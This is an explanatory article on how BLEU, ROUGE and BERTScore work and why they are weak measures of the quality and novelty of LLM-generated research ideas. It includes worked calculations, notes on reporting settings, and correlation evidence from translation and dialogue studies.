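# BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore as measures of the quality and novelty of generated ideas

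## What is being measured when a generated idea is given a score?

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore are formulas for comparing two texts. Each takes a candidate (the text being evaluated) and a reference (a text the evaluator already trusts) and returns a number that goes up as the two become more alike. BLEU comes from machine translation and ROUGE from automatic summarisation. BERTScore came later, in 2019, and counts matches between words of similar meaning as well as identical words. Researchers have since used all three to judge research ideas written by large language models (LLMs), although none of them was designed for that purpose.

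A model reads a problem statement or a set of papers and writes down what a researcher might do next. The idea may be a one-sentence hypothesis or a full plan with a method and experiments. Somebody then has to judge how good it is. The surest way is to do the research, but that is expensive, and models now write ideas much faster than anyone can try them. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu et al., 2026) argues that the bottleneck has therefore moved from producing ideas to evaluating them.

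Evaluators can easily get a reference text from a real paper that they hide from the model. They give the model the material the paper's authors started from, then use the paper's abstract, or a summary of its main idea, as the reference. *AI Idea Bench 2025* (2025) supplies 3,495 papers from leading AI conferences for this purpose, together with the earlier papers that inspired them.

### One idea beside its reference

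Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Zero Shot Hypothesis Proposers*, used ChatGPT to turn biomedical papers into pairs, each with some background and the hypotheses that went with it. One of their published cases concerns heart monitoring. The reference here is a short list of hypotheses from the real paper, where other evaluators would use the abstract. In paraphrase:

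| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | Digital heart monitoring has advanced over 25 years. Remote monitoring of implanted cardiac devices speeds up the detection of events that need action, and improves patient outcomes. Smartwatches, rings and fitness trackers now follow heart rhythm more reliably. |
| Generated idea (candidate) | Remote monitoring and wearables have improved outcomes: fewer hospital stays, better quality of life, fewer deaths. They achieve this through early detection, timely treatment and data for personal treatment plans. Studies of remote monitoring support this hypothesis. |
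| Hypotheses of the held-out paper (reference) | The use of remote monitoring and wearables will keep growing. Artificial intelligence can pick out the alerts that call for action. Smartwatches may replace implanted devices in certain cases. |

The candidate and the reference share a subject but no claims. The reference is about the future, while the candidate lists benefits that doctors have already seen, and its last item is a remark about the hypothesis, which hardly counts as a hypothesis. The original wordings share a run of ten words, "and the use of wearable devices for cardiac rhythm monitoring", because those words are also in the input. The shared words raise the candidate's overlap score (any number computed by matching the words or word vectors of two texts).

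Qi and colleagues also had ChatGPT rate this candidate from 0 to 3. It gave 2 for novelty and 3 each for relevance, significance and verifiability. A language model prompted to rate or compare texts is called an LLM judge.

### Four questions behind one number

A score for the heart-monitoring candidate might stand for the answer to any of four questions:

1. Is it the same idea as the reference?
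2. Is it new, relative to earlier work?
3. Is it good, in the sense of sound, feasible and important?
4. Is it well written?

The generated idea is plainly different from the reference idea. It is hardly new either, since the input already presents better outcomes as an established finding. It is fairly sound for the same reason, and its prose is fluent. Averaging scores for similarity, novelty, soundness and fluency would not measure any one of them.

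Each question also requires different evidence. Sameness can be judged from the reference alone. Novelty has to be judged against the prior-work pool, the earlier texts that might already contain the idea, because a candidate can differ completely from the held-out paper and still repeat something from ten years before. Judging merit requires knowledge of the field, and before anyone runs the experiment, the judgment is partly a forecast. *Tree-of-Ideas* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which many LLM-generated ideas scored much lower after people had carried them out.

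BLEU and ROUGE can rank models differently from ratings by ChatGPT or people. In the main experiment of Qi and colleagues, PMC-LLaMA-13B, a small model with extra training on medical text, came closest to the references, with a BLEU of 22.37 and a ROUGE of 40.45 on papers from August 2023. ChatGPT's ratings for it averaged 1.41 out of 3, among the lowest of 25 settings. The best average, 2.20, went to Llama-2-70b-chat with five worked examples in its prompt, which had a BLEU of 7.63 and a ROUGE of 20.70. Three human evaluators with a biomedical background also rated PMC-LLaMA-13B lower, but by a smaller margin, 1.88 to 2.33. These are extremes from one table, so they don't show how common such disagreement is.

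Gains in feasibility can come with losses in novelty. Li and colleagues' system compares several lines of research and looks for gaps that they share. When the researchers removed the search for shared gaps, the novelty score from their LLM judges fell from 6.36 to 5.11 on a 10-point scale, while feasibility rose from 6.59 to 7.00. With 30 ideas per version, the exact sizes of these changes deserve little weight, but the direction is expected because a less adventurous proposal is usually easier to carry out.

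How an idea is written also affects its score, though less visibly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *LigBench* that LLM judges often favour ideas with longer, more detailed descriptions over terse ones that may be more innovative. To counter this, they have a model rewrite every idea under the same four headings (target, breakthrough, methods, experiments) before comparing them.

Separate scores do not remove all the ambiguity, because researchers use "novelty" to mean different things. In the LigBench procedure, 70 per cent of the novelty score depends on how little an idea resembles the papers retrieved by a literature search, and the rest depends on an LLM's own estimate. Under the rubric in *InsightPro* (2026), an idea can earn a mark for "conceptual novelty" even if its core mechanism is already in the literature, as long as it offers an inspiring perspective. A separate mark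 for contribution covers what the idea adds to the closest earlier work. An idea that scores high on novelty under one of these procedures may not score high under the other.

### Creativity, and two kinds of novelty

The standard definition of creativity in psychology, set out by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger in 2012, requires a creative product to be both original and effective. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this definition to science. Following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, they require an idea to be novel, meaning that it departs from existing knowledge, and valuable, meaning that it is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. Both are needed because novelty alone yields arbitrary ideas and value alone yields redundant ones.

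Rewarding originality alone is more dangerous with language models than the definition of creativity might suggest. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep Research* that original-looking output may rest on unverifiable claims or on connections between sources that the model made up. So creativity covers two of the four questions, novelty and merit, but not resemblance to a particular paper or the quality of the prose.

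Originality needs a further division. Lexical novelty is wording that has not appeared before. Conceptual novelty is a claim, mechanism or combination that earlier work does not contain, however anyone words it. The heart-monitoring case happens to have one of each, if the input stands in for earlier work. The candidate's phrases about hospital stays, quality of life and deaths are absent from the input, but they mainly spell out what "improved outcomes" means: new words for an old claim. The reference's suggestion that smartwatches might replace implanted devices goes the other way. Both kinds of device are in the input, and the new thought hangs on little more than the verb "replace". (Whether some earlier cardiologist had already suggested it is a question for the full prior-work pool.)

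A program that counts unfamiliar words would give the candidate a higher novelty score than the reference, although a reader looking for a new claim would find the reference more novel.

### Tokens, embeddings and correlations

Automatic scores work on tokens, the whole words or pieces of words into which a program splits a text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. BLEU in its common form counts the n-grams of one to four words that the candidate and reference share. The main variants of ROUGE count shared single words or shared word pairs, or measure the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

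Exact matching gives no credit for "heart attack" when the reference has "myocardial infarction". A model can get around this with embeddings, which represent words or whole texts as lists of numbers, often several hundred or more, so that similar uses lie close together. Cosine similarity treats two such lists as vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction, regardless of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and -1 for opposite directions. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) score 1, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0. BERTScore matches the tokens of two texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it correlates better with human judgments than BLEU and ROUGE, especially when two texts express the same meaning in different words.

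Researchers often turn such a similarity into a verdict by choosing a threshold, and what the verdict means depends entirely on the text at the other end of the comparison:

- *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (2024) counts a generated idea and an idea from a real paper as similar when their BERTScore passes a threshold. The comparison text is a reference.
- *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between an idea and the abstracts of its ten most relevant papers to decide whether the idea is novel. The comparison texts are prior work.
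- *FlowPIE* (2026), which presents a system for evolving ideas by recombination, treats two generated ideas as similar when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.65. The comparison text is another candidate, and the aim is to measure diversity.

The arithmetic is nearly identical in the three cases, but a high value is good in the first and bad in the other two.

Researchers usually check a score against human judgment by comparing how the two rank the same ideas. A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose one reader ranks four ideas A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. Spearman's rho, which uses the differences in rank, is then 0.8. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is 4/6, or about 0.67.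 Human readers of research ideas agree much less than that, so researchers are comparing an automatic score with human rankings that themselves differ. The expert raters in *FlowPIE*, doctoral students in computer science, had a Spearman correlation with one another of 0.54 on feasibility, 0.49 on novelty and 0.32 on how exciting an idea was.

### How the scores reached this task

BLEU dates from 2002 and ROUGE from the years just after. Both served tasks in which a source text largely fixes what the output should contain. *PaperRobot* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) was an early step towards generating ideas. It described a program that read biomedical papers, built a network of diseases, chemicals and genes, predicted missing links between them, and wrote an abstract from a title and some related terms. A predicted link counted as a new idea. This is a conceptual notion of novelty, because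 a link can be new even when both of the things it connects are familiar.

They used METEOR, another score that matches words, to measure relevance to the topic. They used BLEU and ROUGE only to measure how much of the generated text remained after a biomedical expert edited 50 of the abstracts, not to grade ideas.

One of their examples shows that a generated abstract can stay on topic and use the right vocabulary without stating a testable hypothesis. The title concerns a protein called Snail, which suppresses the tumour suppressor maspin in prostate cancer cells. The generated abstract mentions Snail, maspin, prostate cancer and two of the right laboratory methods, but it proposes to investigate "the effect of negatively on the expression of maspin" in cells from a different cancer.

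The researchers offered a plagiarism check as evidence that the system was creative. The generated abstracts reused 58.3 per cent of the single words in the human-written input, but only 1.46 per cent of its five-word runs. Because the check compared only wording, it shows that the program did not copy its input at length, but not whether the predicted links were new to biomedicine.

By 2023, researchers were scoring generated ideas themselves by comparing them with references. Qi and colleagues computed BLEU and ROUGE against what they called golden hypotheses, but added their four ratings because they thought the space of possible hypotheses was too large for word overlap alone. Ideas from SciMON, a system from the same period, were scored with ROUGE and BERTScore, among other measures. *Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators* (2024), the follow-up to Qi and colleagues'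 work, still plotted BLEU, but *ResearchAgent* (2024) dropped references on the grounds that a single core paper may lead to many valid ideas, and relied on LLM and human judges. *LDC* (2024) gave its LLM judge related papers to read, especially to help it rate novelty, and checked the results against expert ratings.

Researchers still disagree about whether generated ideas can be scored against a reference. Li and colleagues (2026) wrote that idea generation has no ground-truth references, "rendering automatic metrics inapplicable". However, *Graph Your Way to Inspiration* (2026) includes a matching test in which a real paper's motivation is the "correct answer" and three similar-sounding motivations are the wrong ones. In *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing*, Garg, Shaik and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate position on a related task, writing a paper's introduction. They keep ROUGE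 mainly so that others can compare results with older work, and stress that the published introduction is only one of many acceptable versions.

*FlowPIE*, a 2026 paper, still reports BERTScore, using IdeaBench, a benchmark of 2,374 influential biomedical papers. Of the five complete systems it compares, Chain-of-Ideas had the lowest BERTScore against the held-out target papers, 0.482, and the highest novelty score, 0.926. FlowPIE's own system had the highest BERTScore, 0.559, and the second-highest novelty score, 0.825, so the two scores do not simply trade off. BERTScore and a separate 0-to-10 grade for overlap of ideas both measure closeness to the target papers, but Chain-of-Ideas, last on BERTScore, came second on the overlap grade, with 7.24.

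## How do BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore turn two texts into a number?

All three scores split the candidate and the reference into small units, measure how much the units match, and divide that amount by the length of one of the texts. Dividing by the candidate's length gives precision, the share of the candidate that also appears in the reference. Dividing by the reference's length gives recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers.

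Take this one-sentence idea as the reference:

> we use contrastive training to reduce hallucination in summarization

Contrastive training shows a model matched good and bad examples until it can tell them apart. A hallucination, here, is a statement in a summary that the source text does not support. Now take three candidates:

- Candidate A: "we use contrastive training to increase hallucination in summarization"
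- Candidate B: "summaries invent fewer facts when models learn from matched true and false pairs"
- Candidate C: "we delete every sentence whose source evidence cannot be retrieved"

Candidate A states the opposite of the reference's claim, candidate B states the same claim in other words, and candidate C proposes a different remedy for the same problem. A reader looking for the reference's idea would pick B.

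### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM based BLEU on n-gram precision, the fraction of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in the reference. The usual version calculates this for runs of one, two, three and four words.

If BLEU used n-gram precision alone, a candidate could score well by repeating one word from the reference. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of the candidate "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so the precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each n-gram's count at the number of times it occurs in the reference. The reference contains "the" twice, so the precision drops to 2/7.

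Candidate A has nine words and shares eight of them with the reference, so its one-word precision is 8/9. The changed word appears in two of its eight two-word runs, three of its seven three-word runs and four of its six four-word runs, so the precisions for those lengths are 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6.

BLEU combines the four precisions by a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

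BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference. Candidate A is as long as the reference, so it escapes the penalty, and its BLEU is the fourth root of 0.127, or about 0.60. (Many papers multiply BLEU by 100 and would print 60.)

BLEU includes the penalty because precision alone favours very short texts. The four words "we use contrastive training" have perfect precision at every length, but the penalty of e^(1 − 9/4) lowers their BLEU to 0.29.

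Candidate B shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU is 0. Candidate C shares only the word "we". Its one-word precision is 1/10, but its two-, three- and four-word precisions are all 0. BLEU multiplies the four precisions together, so candidate C also scores 0.

Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for whole test sets, where this hardly matters. At the corpus level, a program divides the total matches across all candidates by their total n-grams, for each n-gram length. Pooling A, B and C gives precisions of 9/32, 6/29, 4/26 and 2/23 and a BLEU of 0.17, whereas the average of their three separate scores is 0.20. C's "we" counts towards the pooled score, although C's own score is zero. Anyone who scores ideas one at a time, to rank them or to reward a model, is using BLEU at the sentence level, where zeros are common.

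Smoothing is the standard repair. It replaces the zero counts with small positive ones, and there are many ways to do that. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven. The first three of their formulas change the example as follows:

| Treatment of zero counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace each zero with 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
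| Add 1 to matches and totals, for runs of two words or more | 0.66 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Replace successive zeros with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Candidate C's score varies fivefold depending on the smoothing formula, which authors often don't report. Candidate B scores below C under every formula because smoothing doesn't distinguish a restatement from an irrelevant sentence.

For translation, smoothing brings sentence scores closer to human judgment. On translations into English, Chen and Cherry found that the average Kendall's tau between BLEU and people's preferences for individual sentences was 0.165 without smoothing and 0.224 to 0.236 with it. Even the highest of these correlations is weak, although BLEU was designed for translation.

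### ROUGE

ROUGE is a family of scores. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), designed it for summaries, where the worry is that a summary has left something out, so its basic form divides by the length of the reference:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference

Candidate A has a ROUGE-1 of 8/9, or 0.89, and a ROUGE-2 of 6/8, or 0.75. These scores equal its BLEU precisions only because A and the reference have the same number of words.

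ROUGE-L does without a fixed n. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In candidate A, that is every word except "increase", so the LCS is eight words long. With m words in the reference and n in the candidate, the score is an F-measure, a weighted mean of recall and precision:

R = LCS/m, P = LCS/n

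F = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β² × P)

β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. At β = 1, the F-measure becomes F1, which weights the two equally. For the summarisation contests on which Lin tested ROUGE, β was so large that only recall mattered. This was reasonable because the contests fixed the approximate length of the summaries, from about 10 words to 400. Research ideas usually have no such limit. A text that copied the nine-word reference and added a hundred unrelated words would have a ROUGE-L recall of 1 but an F1 of about 0.15. It is therefore hard to interpret a long-winded model's ROUGE score without knowing whether it is recall or F1.

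Candidate A has a recall, precision and F1 of 0.89. Candidate C matches only the word "we", so its recall is 1/9 (0.11), its precision is 1/10 (0.10) and its F1 is 2/19 (0.11). Candidate B scores 0.

Lin chose the subsequence because it partly reflects word order. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2, since each shares only the pair "the gunman". ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.50. But it counts only one shared subsequence, so "the gunman police killed" also scores 0.50, although it contains both "the gunman" and "police killed". ROUGE-S, another measure in the family, counts every pair of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, however far apart. It gives "the gunman police killed" 0.33 and "the gunman kill police" 0.17. ROUGE-S does not correct the main example,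 where candidate A contains 28 of the reference's 36 word pairs and scores 0.78.

A program can treat a text of several sentences, such as an abstract, as one long string of words or compare it sentence by sentence. In Lin's summary-level version, the program compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the words that match. For example, if one candidate sentence matches the first and second words of a five-word reference sentence, and another matches the first, third and fifth, the pooled match is four words out of five. The two methods can give different results for the same abstract, and papers call both ROUGE-L.

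The scores so far, with β = 1 and no smoothing, are:

| Candidate | Relation to the reference | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opposite claim | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| B | Same idea, other words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Different idea | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

The opposite claim scores highest by a wide margin. On ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, the restatement scores lowest, below a different idea that happens to begin with "we". The example is extreme, because two real abstracts on one subject share dozens of ordinary words and technical terms and so rarely score 0. But those shared words raise every pair's score, whatever the abstracts claim.

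### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to correct the way candidate B is scored. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore also matches the words of two texts, but it lets two different words match partially.

First, an encoder (BERT, or a similar language model) turns each token of both texts into an embedding. These embeddings are contextual, meaning that a token's numbers depend on the sentence around it, so "training" in "contrastive training" and in "marathon training" gets two different vectors. The program then computes the cosine similarity of every reference token with every candidate token. For recall, it takes each reference token's highest cosine with any candidate token and averages these maxima over the reference. For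 precision, it does the same from the candidate's side:

R = average, over reference tokens, of the highest cosine with a candidate token

P = average, over candidate tokens, of the highest cosine with a reference token

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

To see the matching at work, take two words of the reference, "reduce" and "hallucination", and two words of candidate B, "invent" and "fewer". The cosines in this table are invented for illustration:

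| | invent | fewer |
|---|---|---|
| reduce | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| hallucination | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The best match for "reduce" is "fewer", at 0.70, and the best for "hallucination" is "invent", at 0.60. Recall is the average of these, 0.65. The columns have the same two maxima, so precision and F1 are also 0.65. BLEU and ROUGE would both be 0 for these four words. If the candidate had a third word whose best cosine was 0.20, recall would stay at 0.65, but precision would fall to 0.50 and F1 to 0.57.

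BERTScore matches tokens greedily, pairing each one with the most similar token in the other text even if that token is already paired. It therefore has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping. A candidate that repeated "hallucination" ten times could have high precision, and only its poor recall would lower the score.

So BERTScore can give candidate B credit for its meaning, but it may still score A higher. Eight of A's nine words also appear in the reference, in almost the same context, so their cosines will be close to 1. If those cosines were 0.98, A would average 0.87 even if "increase" and "reduce" had a cosine of 0. In practice that cosine will be much higher, because an encoder learns from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in similar contexts. Tests with antonyms and negations have found BERTScore insensitive to both. Every word of B depends on an approximate match,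 so B could outscore A only if those matches were, on average, almost as close as matches between identical words. The averaging contributes to this problem at least as much as the embeddings do, because the word that reverses the claim counts for only one-ninth of the average, and in a 200-word abstract it would count for 1/200.

Context gives BERTScore some sensitivity to word order. Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which use the same words but differ in meaning. They measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. On ordinary pairs of questions, BLEU scored 0.707 and BERTScore's F1 scored 0.761. On the scrambled pairs, BLEU dropped to 0.527, close to guessing, and BERTScore dropped to 0.685, which means it was still wrong in nearly a third of the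 comparisons.

An optional step gives rare words more weight. The weight is the inverse document frequency (idf), the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts in the test set that contain the word. If "hallucination" had three times the weight of "reduce" in the table above, recall would be (1 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.60) ÷ 4, or 0.625. The weighting keeps common words like "we" and "in" from dominating the score. It may also reduce the penalty for candidate A's mistake, since verbs like "reduce" and "increase" are common in research abstracts and would carry little weight. Because the weights come from the whole test set, adding other papers to the set can change the score of an unchanged pair of texts.

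Users of BERTScore also have to choose whether to report precision, recall or F1. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation, but when they compared twelve image-captioning systems, recall had a correlation of 0.888 with one human measure of the systems' quality, compared with 0.322 for F1 and -0.105 for precision. Weighting recall by idf raised its correlation to 0.917. A caption loses precision when it mentions something the reference leaves out, even if it is true of the picture.

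### Settings that change the numbers

The BLEU formula doesn't define what counts as a word. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one translation system's output using several common ways of splitting and cleaning the text. For German to English, BLEU was 31.2 with one widely used tokeniser and 33.0 with the one built into the official scoring script. This 1.8-point difference was the largest across twelve language directions, and the typical difference was about 1 point. Ignoring capitalisation raised the 33.0 to 34.2. These differences are larger than many of the improvements translation papers report.

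Some older systems replaced every rare word with the same placeholder. If a researcher does this to the reference as well, any two rare words match. In Post's English-to-Finnish example, this raised BLEU from 22.2 to 25.4. It would be an especially serious problem for research ideas, where the rare words include the names of new methods, because the names of two unrelated methods would count as the same word.

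A spelling difference can lower an exact-matching score as much as a reversed claim does. If a candidate copies the reference but writes "summarisation" with an s, one of its nine words no longer matches, and its ROUGE-L is 0.89, the same as candidate A, which reverses the claim. Its BLEU is higher than A's, 0.86 against 0.60, but only because the altered word comes at the end of the sentence, where it breaks fewer runs of matching words.

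Stemming cuts words down to a common root so that different forms of a word can match. With stemming, "police kill the gunman" fully matches "police killed the gunman". It doesn't help candidate B, because the Porter stemmer, the usual choice for ROUGE, turns "summaries" into "summari" and "summarization" into "summar". Researchers can also have ROUGE ignore very common words. Leaving out "we", "to" and "in" would change candidate C's ROUGE-L to 0 and candidate A's to 5/6, or 0.83.

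Papers often fail to record these choices. Post could not determine the BLEU configuration used in four of seven well-known translation papers, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) examined the use of ROUGE in more than two thousand publications. Most left out details needed to reproduce their scores, and many relied on unofficial software with defects that produced wrong scores. The software defects are the worse problem, because a paper can describe its settings accurately and still report an incorrect score.

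BERTScore varies most with the choice of encoder and with rescaling. An encoder's cosines may fill only a small part of the possible range. According to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the metric's designers, scores from the large RoBERTa model, which they recommend for English, often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. When the GitHub user dzf0023 (2023) asked about a seemingly respectable BERTScore of 0.80, Felix Wu, one of the designers, replied that two random sentences score about 0.83.

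The designers' remedy is to compute the average score b of a large number of random sentence pairs and stretch the scale so that this average becomes 0:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

Rescaling turns the 0.80 from GitHub into -0.13. In the documentation of *bert-score 0.3.13*, the designers' own software, one set of example texts has an F1 of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of candidates, since it applies the same linear formula to all of them, but a threshold chosen for one scale doesn't work on the other. Under a rule that two ideas are "similar" above 0.8, those example texts would pass on the raw scale and fail on the rescaled one. Most pairs of random sentences would also pass on the raw scale.

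Hugging Face's widely used BERTScore wrapper leaves rescaling and idf weighting off unless the user turns them on. A newer implementation, modern_bert_score, also leaves them off, but it uses a different encoder, ModernBERT, so its raw scores are on a different scale. The large RoBERTa model reads at most 512 tokens and the original package cuts off the rest, so a long research plan is scored only on its opening.

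Readers can sometimes infer part of how a paper computed its BERTScores, even when the paper doesn't say. The BERTScores in FlowPIE's comparison of five idea-generating systems ranged from 0.482 to 0.559. Raw scores from the large RoBERTa model are almost never that low, so these scores were either rescaled or computed with another encoder. If they were rescaled with a baseline of about 0.83, the gap between the best and worst systems is about 0.013 on the raw scale.

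Comparisons within one study are safer, provided that the same program scored every system with the same settings. The gap of nearly 15 BLEU points between PMC-LLaMA-13B and Llama-2-70b-chat in the study by Qi and colleagues is far too large to come from tokenisation. Comparing either score with a BLEU score from another paper is riskier, even when both papers used biomedical hypotheses. Post wrote a program called SacreBLEU to make such comparisons possible for translation. It applies its own tokenisation, so users never process the reference themselves, and it prints a short line that users can easily copy into a paper. The line records the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the smoothing method, the tokeniser and the software version. The bert-score package prints a similar line with the encoder, the layer it took the embeddings from, and whether idf weighting was on.

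## Why does comparison with a reference work better for translation than for open-ended writing?

An overlap score, even if computed correctly, is useful only if closeness to the reference goes with quality. The central idea of *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) is that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. This holds only if good candidates lie near a reference and bad ones lie farther away. Otherwise, the score penalises good candidates unfairly or rewards bad ones.

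### What a source sentence fixes

In translation, acceptable answers resemble each other because they all have to convey the same source sentence. Two translators working independently will mention the same people, events and numbers, and will differ mainly in word choice and sentence structure. Papineni and colleagues gave three human translations of a Chinese sentence about the army's obedience to the Party. One calls its subject a "guide to action", another a "guiding principle" and the third a "practical guide", but all three mention a guide of some sort, the armed forces and the Party. A good fourth translation shared 17 of its 18 words with at least one of the three, while a bad one shared 8 of its 14. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures were 10 out of 17 and 1 out of 13.

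Open-ended writing tasks have many acceptable answers that differ in content as well as wording. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie to a friend. In the reference reply, the friend declines and asks to do something active, while in the model's reply, the friend accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they have no words in common, so the model's reply gets a BLEU of 0. Better matching of synonyms wouldn't help, because the replies mean different things and even a perfect measure of shared meaning ought to score the pair low.

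A translation that looks nothing like any reference is probably wrong, but a reply that differs that much from its reference may be either wrong or a different good reply, and the score is the same in both cases. Stories, long answers and research ideas have the same problem. For example, the heart-monitoring background would have supported plenty of hypotheses besides those in the real paper. Summaries fall in between, because the source article fixes the facts but not which of them are worth keeping.

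### The evidence from translation

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on Chinese news translated into English by three commercial programs and two people. They computed BLEU on about 500 sentences with two references each, then had human judges rate a random sample of the translations from 1 to 5. Ten native English speakers judged only how readable and fluent the translations were. Ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States rated the same translations and could check them against the source. BLEU's linear correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

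These figures are remarkable, but they rest on five points that fall into two groups. The three programs had BLEU scores of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the two human translators had 0.19 and 0.26. A score that only distinguished people from programs would correlate strongly with the ratings. The comparison between the two people is more informative. The English speakers clearly preferred the second translator, a native English speaker, to the first, who was native in neither language. BLEU also scored the second translator higher, but the bilingual judges, who were Chinese speakers, found no reliable difference between the two. Papineni and colleagues took this as a sign that the bilingual judges cared more about accuracy than fluency.

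Even the better translator scored only 0.26, and the same person's score rose to 0.35 when the number of references went from two to four. So a good translation can differ greatly from any particular reference. BLEU still works because it is used to compare systems, and it averages over many sentences. A program that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but other programs can lose points in the same way, and over a large test set these losses tend to cancel out. Papineni and colleagues warned that scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgments.

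Averaging cancels out chance mismatches with the reference only if they affect all systems equally. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) describes a case where they did not. In a 2005 American government evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, human judges ranked one of seven entries first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. People who knew only English had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. In one sentence, they wrote "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" where it had "meddling". Two judges gave that sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it kept. A rival system's version had about as many matching n-grams but got 3 and 2.

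BLEU accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in the judges' scores for meaning across all seven entries, but 87 per cent without the human-edited entry. The other six were statistical systems of one type, trained on the same data, and their developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU.

In a second test, the researchers trained a statistical French-to-English system on only 1/64 of the available data, so that its BLEU score was just above that of Systran, a program built from hand-written rules. Compared with three judges' ratings of 300 sentences from each system, BLEU badly underrated Systran. The researchers concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways.

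They also showed that many bad translations can match the references as closely as a tolerable one. BLEU checks word order only within short runs, so a program can cut a candidate wherever a pair of neighbouring words doesn't appear in any reference, then rearrange the pieces without lowering the score. One 18-token translation from the 2005 evaluation breaks into eight such pieces, which can be arranged in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 ways, most of them gibberish. Real translation systems seldom shuffle their output like this, so the calculation is better evidence of how coarse the score is than of how often it fails.

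In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter counted a correlation of 0.85 or more as high and one from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, using cut-offs from medicine, where researchers ask whether an easy measurement, such as viral load, can stand in for patients' health. The correlations were mostly medium or high for whole translation systems, but poor for individual translations and for other kinds of text generation, whether for systems or single texts.

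Results for whole translation systems also varied widely. At the yearly WMT translation conference, the correlation for systems translating news from German to English was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. In the opposite direction, it was -0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. Because the correlation varied this much within one language pair and one type of text, a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

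Open-endedness can't explain all the poor results outside translation. Only one surveyed paper compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output. It studied the wording of phrases that identify an object, which leaves little choice about what to say, and all its correlations were low or negative.

### Dialogue and long answers

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on casual conversations from Twitter and technical-support chats about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. The replies came from several kinds of model, some of which picked an existing reply from a collection while others wrote a new one. These are the Spearman correlations between the scores and human ratings of individual replies:

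| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, runs of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Greedy matching of word embeddings | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Half of the judges against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic scores had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings on Ubuntu. Greedy matching works much like BERTScore, but with embeddings that ignore context. The last row shows that the judges agreed closely about which replies were good, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the lack of significant correlation.

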